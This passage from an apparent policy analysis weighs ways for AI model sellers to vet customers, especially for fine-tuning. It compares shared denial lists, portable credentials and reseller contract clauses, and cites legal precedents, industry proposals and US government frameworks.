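In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 defamation award against a credit agency that had wrongly told five subscribers a building firm was bankrupt. A teenager working for the agency had confused the firm with one of the firm's former employees. A channel could lower the risk of such a claim by reporting only what it knows. "We could not confirm this applicant's identity" is much easier to defend than "this applicant is a fraudster", though the next channel may draw the same conclusion from either.

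A listed customer's right to an explanation depends largely on where the customer is and whether they are a person or a company. Under the GDPR, a company director can generally ask what information the list holds about them and where that information came from, and can have errors corrected. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives individuals similar rights over reports that companies use to judge them for credit, jobs and some other transactions. Nobody has tested whether the Act would apply to a list of AI customers. It doesn't protect companies, so an American firm that OpenAI listed by mistake might have no right to know.

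The channels could give everyone these rights by contract. The channel that makes an entry would tell the customer at once, name the reason code and the expiry date, and explain how to object. Someone who hadn't made the original decision would review objections within, say, ten working days. If the channel upheld the entry, the customer could appeal to an outside reviewer with the power to remove it, as customers of British banks can.

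OpenAI currently refuses to explain individual verification decisions, and an explanation can help a criminal try again. But the channels could tell a firm that it is on the list for a forged document without telling it how the forgery was detected. They could show that detail to the reviewer instead.

Corrections also have to reach every channel. If each channel downloads a copy of the list, an old copy can keep causing refusals after the original entry is deleted. Private set intersection avoids this if each company keeps its own entries and answers searches as they come in, because a deleted entry won't match any later search.

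### Listing only confirmed abusers

Many of these problems shrink if the list leaves out ordinary refusals and includes only customers a channel has banned for serious misuse and applicants it has caught in a serious deception. As with Cifas, the channel would need evidence it was willing to show a reviewer.

Requiring evidence before listing a customer would leave many malicious applicants off the list. Suppose a channel has enough evidence to list three of the nine malicious applicants it refuses, and wrongly lists one honest firm in 2,000. Suppose also that the list is binding and that 30% of listed malicious applicants can return under a new identity. About 77% of malicious applicants could then keep applying after a refusal, because they were never listed or have a new identity. Their overall chance of getting in would be about 25%.

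| Type of list | Malicious firms that get in, out of 10 | Honest firms shut out everywhere, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 3.4 | Fewer than 1 |
| All refusals, binding | 1.4 | About 500 |
| All refusals, advisory | 2.3 | About 4 |
| Confirmed abusers, binding | 2.5 | About 5 |

On these made-up figures, the narrow list does nearly as well as the advisory one and needs far fewer reviews. Making the narrow list advisory too would reduce the legal risk and the harm from a wrong entry. Four channels might have a dozen matches a year between them instead of hundreds, and a match would usually be worth reviewing.

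The table also leaves out the narrow list's main use, because it counts only people turned away when they apply, and much of the best evidence comes from customers a channel has already admitted. When OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba, it had usage records and could have shown a reviewer why it suspended them. A seller that has only a suspicious application form usually can't show a reviewer why it refused the applicant.

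A narrow list might not have stopped the first attack on the hospital. If a court had convicted the director of the firm that applied to OpenAI of the earlier fraud, and the firm had hidden this when asked, OpenAI might have had enough grounds to list them both. If the risk screening had only found the director's name in a news story, OpenAI wouldn't have had enough. Once investigators had traced the attack to the tuned model, though, Microsoft could have listed the firm and its director, and Google would have been warned if they applied there next.

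## Whether channels could agree on common admission standards

A shared denial list is useful only if the channels that contribute to it vet their applicants closely. Judging by what they publish, some check very little. AWS doesn't ask Claude customers who owns them, and Microsoft doesn't ask ordinary customers what they want a model for. A common standard would set a minimum that every channel has to check.

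A common standard could take at least three forms. Each channel could use the same checklist, customers could get a credential once and show it to every channel, or developers could write the checks into their contracts with resellers. To compare these, suppose that Google and Microsoft both let new customers fine-tune a current model, and the software company in Ghent wants to try both.

### A checklist that each channel applies itself

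The company sends Google its registration number, its owners' names and a description of the claims it wants to sort. Google looks up the number in the Belgian business register, compares the owners with sanctions lists and makes a decision. The company then sends the same information to Microsoft, which repeats the checks and may decide differently.

A regulator or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could write the checklist. If each application takes an employee two hours at $50 an hour, applying to both sellers costs the company $200. That is four months' spending for a customer who would spend $50 a month on the model.

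It is less clear who would audit the channels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check developers' practices and safety claims. But it focuses on companies that develop frontier models, so an auditor following it might examine Anthropic's vetting without looking at how AWS vets Claude customers.

A channel could technically comply by asking every question and ignoring the answers. AWS gives new Claude customers access as soon as they submit a form, and that form would satisfy a checklist that required only a stated purpose.

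Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, since a customer refused by one can order from another. Members of their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, agree to check who each customer is and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. Some of those suppliers were members of the consortium.

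### A credential the customer gets once

With a portable credential, the Ghent company proves who it is only once:

1. It gives an issuer its registration papers and its owners' names, and an employee shows a passport.
2. The issuer checks these and signs a small digital file that lists what it checked and when the file expires. It signs with a secret key, and anyone can test the signature with the issuer's public key. If someone changes a single letter in the file, the test fails.
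3. The company sends the file to Google and Microsoft. Each tests the signature and checks that the issuer hasn't withdrawn the credential.
4. Each seller asks what the company wants to tune and screens the job.

Anthropic's account linking carries one developer's approval to several clouds, whereas a credential could work for every developer's models.

Parts of a common admission standard exist outside AI. Companies that trade securities use a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that typically costs between €50 and €100 a year. The code's public record lists a company's parent companies but not the individuals who own it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed "business wallets", which would let companies store official documents digitally and present them across the EU.

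The organisation running the scheme would decide what issuers must check and would audit them. Auditing issuers should be easier than auditing every channel, because there would be fewer issuers. The Ghent company would pay one fee and spend perhaps two hours in total.

A careless channel could rely on the credential alone. But the credential would show only that a company exists and who owns it, and a fraudster can own a properly registered company. The scheme could also recreate the problem of inconsistent vetting among issuers, since an applicant refused by one could try another, and every channel would accept a credential from the least strict issuer.

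### Contract clauses that bind resellers

A developer can also set the standard itself. Its contract with Google to sell its model would list the checks Google must make before tuning the model for anyone, and would require Google to apply the same rules to any local company that resells Google's cloud. Anthropic already uses some of this power by having AWS ask new Claude customers to fill out a form and by barring certain resellers on Google Cloud.

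The Ghent company would apply to Google and Microsoft as it does now, but each would ask the questions set by the model's developer. The amount of paperwork would depend on how many developers' models the company wanted to try. If OpenAI required a tax number and Anthropic a client reference, the company would need two sets of papers even if it bought both models from the same cloud.

The developer would be the natural auditor of resellers, because it can make inspection a condition of the sale. A reseller could still formally comply by asking customers the developer's questions and approving everyone who answers. Inspecting the paperwork wouldn't reveal this, but the developer could test for it by submitting applications from invented companies with forged documents.

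Suppose a reseller wrongly admits 10% of malicious applicants. The chance that it catches all of 30 test applications is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

so if it does catch all 30, the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 10%. To show in the same way that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 tests. The result applies only to applicants who are about as good at deception as the testers. Even so, a test of this kind measures whom the reseller lets in, which a checklist audit may not.

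### A specimen minimum for fine-tuning

The following standard is an illustration, and no channel or public body has adopted it. It would apply to fine-tuning closed models but not to ordinary use.

1. **Verified entity.** The channel confirms the customer's registration in an official register, or by other documents if there is no register, and confirms that the applicant may act for it.
2. **Owners.** The customer names everyone who owns at least 25% of it or controls it.
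3. **Stated purpose.** The customer describes what the tuned model will do and who will use it, and updates the description if this changes.
4. **Job screening.** The channel screens the training file and tests the finished model, including for help with fraud and computer crime.
5. **Retained logs.** The channel keeps the stated purpose and detailed screening results for as long as the model is in use and for a year afterwards.
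6. **Notice of suspension.** If the channel suspends the customer for misuse, it tells the customer why and how to appeal, and tells the model's developer within two working days.

The table shows how much of this each channel already publishes, based on the pages described in earlier sections. A dash means those pages don't cover the item, though the channel's fine-tuning terms may.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud Agent Platform |
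|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified entity | Yes, by photo ID, business records or both | – | Partly: name and website, for Claude | – |
| Owners | – | – | – | – |
| Stated purpose | Partly: may ask | Partly: for Limited Access models | Partly: for Claude | – |
| Job screening | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Retained logs | – | Partly: pass or fail only | For ordinary use of some models | For ordinary use of some models |
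| Notice of suspension | – | – | Partly: may first email users of OpenAI's models | – |

OpenAI comes closest, but it is closing its fine-tuning service. Amazon's entries for Claude describe ordinary use because customers can no longer fine-tune Claude there.

The specimen standard might well have stopped the hospital's attackers. Microsoft would have learned the director's name if the director owned or controlled the firm, but it would still have had to discover the earlier fraud itself. Job screening would probably have done more, because 5,000 deceptive emails should fail a test for fraud. The Ghent company would easily pass the first three items, but its accident claims might still fail the screening for violence, so the standard would need to let a person review such files.

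### What companies and researchers have proposed

Several proposals to make cloud companies "know their customers" concern computing power rather than access to finished models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Their proposal does not cover large-scale use of finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes that AWS, Microsoft and Google verify customers whose computing exceeds a set amount, and that those customers' names be checked against international watchlists.

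These schemes would miss the firm in the hospital example, because its tuning job needed far too little computing to reach the threshold. The Commerce Department's proposed identity rule for foreign cloud customers doesn't depend on such a threshold, but it too applies to renting computers.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, separates checks on people who rent computing power from checks on people who use models. For users of models with dangerous abilities, it suggests measures including verifying identity, asking for the intended use and evidence of responsible use, and reporting suspicious activity to the police. It expects these checks to take time and money, and it worries about linking people's real names to private conversations. Limiting the checks to fine-tuning would avoid much of this privacy problem, though training files can be private too.

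By mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, hadn't settled on common customer checks. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards against biological misuse by how widely they appear in members' safety frameworks. All the frameworks include training models to refuse dangerous requests, but only some include screening for sanctioned countries, and the Forum classes identity verification as experimental or proposed. The Forum also notes that refusal training may be less robust in models that customers can fine-tune, which is a reason to apply the strictest customer checks to those models.

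The Frontier Model Forum has since published work on AI agents, distillation and cyber risks. None of the titles on its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, is about customer vetting, though some of the reports may discuss it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework as promising know-your-customer screening "for users with high output needs" and limits on "at-will fine tuning" in NeMo Customizer, a tool made by the chip company Nvidia. Screening by output volume would probably miss the hospital's attackers, who needed only a small training file and one convincing email. The reviewers gave the framework 0% for evidence that its containment measures would be sufficient.

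Government work has mostly focused on the models. By May 2026, all the leading American developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The centre had completed more than 40 assessments. It might be a good body to write a vetting standard, but these agreements concern what a model can do and don't cover who may buy it.

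*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a matrix that relates kinds of access to their security risks. RUSI designed it mainly for outside experts who evaluate models, but a similar matrix for customers could require little vetting for ordinary use and more for fine-tuning.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a broader international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. AWS earned certification under it in 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. But the standard lets each organisation choose many of its own controls, so two certified sellers can vet customers quite differently.

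In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell other companies' models in most of the cases described here, aren't among them.

### Whether the US framework sets conditions on customers

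The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets no conditions on ordinary customers. It has no identity check, no question about owners and no rule on fine-tuning. It asks agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order also rules out using the framework provisions as authority for a mandatory licence.

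The framework itself could go further, but outsiders can't tell. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it.

In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were, according to a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. The wider release followed in July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' AI releases.

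De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that about 100 organisations had access by August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. This early-access allowlist covers more than one developer's models, but it isn't yet a common standard because applicants can't find out what they would have to prove.

### Why a channel might not want a standard

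Suppose two resellers offer the same model at the same price. Each attracts 1,000 honest customers, and each customer is worth $500 a year in profit. Strict vetting costs $100 per customer. If only one reseller is strict, a tenth of its customers go to the other to avoid the paperwork. Each reseller's annual profit is then:

| | The other vets lightly | The other vets strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Vets lightly | $500,000 | $550,000 |
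| Vets strictly | $360,000 | $400,000 |

A reseller earns more by vetting lightly, whatever the other reseller does. The figures are invented and leave out the harm from misuse, much of which falls on people like the hospital's patients. If a reseller expected to pay for that harm, strict vetting might become the cheaper choice.

Recently, Microsoft dropped its registration form for most models, and AWS opened most of Bedrock's models to customers by default. Both changes are consistent with competitive pressure to loosen vetting, but neither company has cited competition as a reason, and each may simply have decided that monitoring worked better.

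A developer can refuse to supply a reseller that vets lightly, which ends that reseller's profit on the model. Anthropic showed that it will give up revenue for a rule when it banned Chinese-owned companies, but cutting off a whole cloud would cost it far more. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, so Anthropic can't easily threaten to leave them.

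Withholding only fine-tuning would be more credible. The reseller could keep selling ordinary access, so both companies would lose fairly little business if they couldn't agree. Developers already offer different features in different channels, so this would need no new kind of contract.

That would solve the problem for one developer's models, but a customer could still go to a developer with lighter rules. Developers would need to agree on minimum standards to prevent this. Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle to such an agreement than to a binding denial list, because developers would agree on what to ask customers but each would still decide whom to refuse.

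### The case against a common standard

If every channel requires the same document, an honest applicant without it is shut out everywhere. This could happen to a sole trader, a university laboratory with no registration number of its own, or a company from a country whose business register isn't online. A common standard could reduce this harm by specifying what a channel must establish about an applicant and accepting several kinds of evidence for it. Each channel would still make its own decision, so the applicant would get more than one chance.

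The forms are also a greater burden for small customers, because the Ghent company, unlike a bank, has no staff dedicated to filling them in. Applying the standard only to fine-tuning would spare most small customers. A credential would help the rest if the fee were low and foreign companies could get one.

Large sellers may benefit from common standards too. If an audit costs $200,000 a year, Microsoft would hardly notice, but a start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend a tenth of that on it. The large companies would probably also write the rules. Stan (2026) makes a similar complaint about the White House framework in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, since big developers saw the framework in advance while open-source developers were largely left out. De Mooy expects that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate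 access.

Publishing the standard and giving small sellers a vote on it would address part of this complaint. Exempting small sellers from the checks would not work, because malicious applicants would go to them. A better option would be to keep the checks and make the audit cheaper, perhaps by replacing the full inspection with 30 test applications.

A standard that every seller has to accept may also end up weak. In the earlier example of three careful channels (10% errors) and one lax one (50%), 64% of malicious applicants who tried all four got in. Suppose the channels agree on a minimum that still lets through 20%. If the fourth channel improves to meet it and the others stay as they are, the figure falls to 42%. But if the three careful channels relax to the minimum, it is

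1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

or 59%, which is hardly better than having no standard. The minimum therefore has to leave developers free to demand more, and someone has to check that strict channels don't use it as an excuse to do less.

A vague promise to adopt shared standards is easy to keep. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would join a forum to develop and adopt shared safety standards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on whether they had kept their promises. It counted this one as kept if a company had established or joined a forum for developing standards, even if the company hadn't shown that it had adopted any.

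Open-weight models limit what any of these designs can achieve, and long forms may drive even honest customers to them. The US government seems unlikely to close this gap soon. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the government planned to leave such models out of its review. This is a good reason to keep the standard short and reserve the strictest checks for models well ahead of the open ones.

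### Earlier refusals

Even with a good common standard, one channel wouldn't know that another had refused an applicant. If OpenAI had refused the hospital's attackers because of the director's past, Microsoft would have repeated the checks and might have missed what OpenAI found. A credential wouldn't show the refusal either, because it records only the checks that the customer passed. A denial list would show it, but would also bring the mistakes and legal risks that come with such lists.

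A standard could get some of the benefit by having AI sellers ask applicants whether another seller has refused or suspended them for suspected misuse in the past two years. Insurers often ask a similar question about refused or cancelled cover. An honest company could explain what had happened, and no seller would have to disclose anything to a competitor. The hospital's attackers would probably have lied, or said truthfully that OpenAI never gave them a reason. But if Microsoft later found out they had lied, it could have closed their account for the false answer without having to prove what the emails were for.
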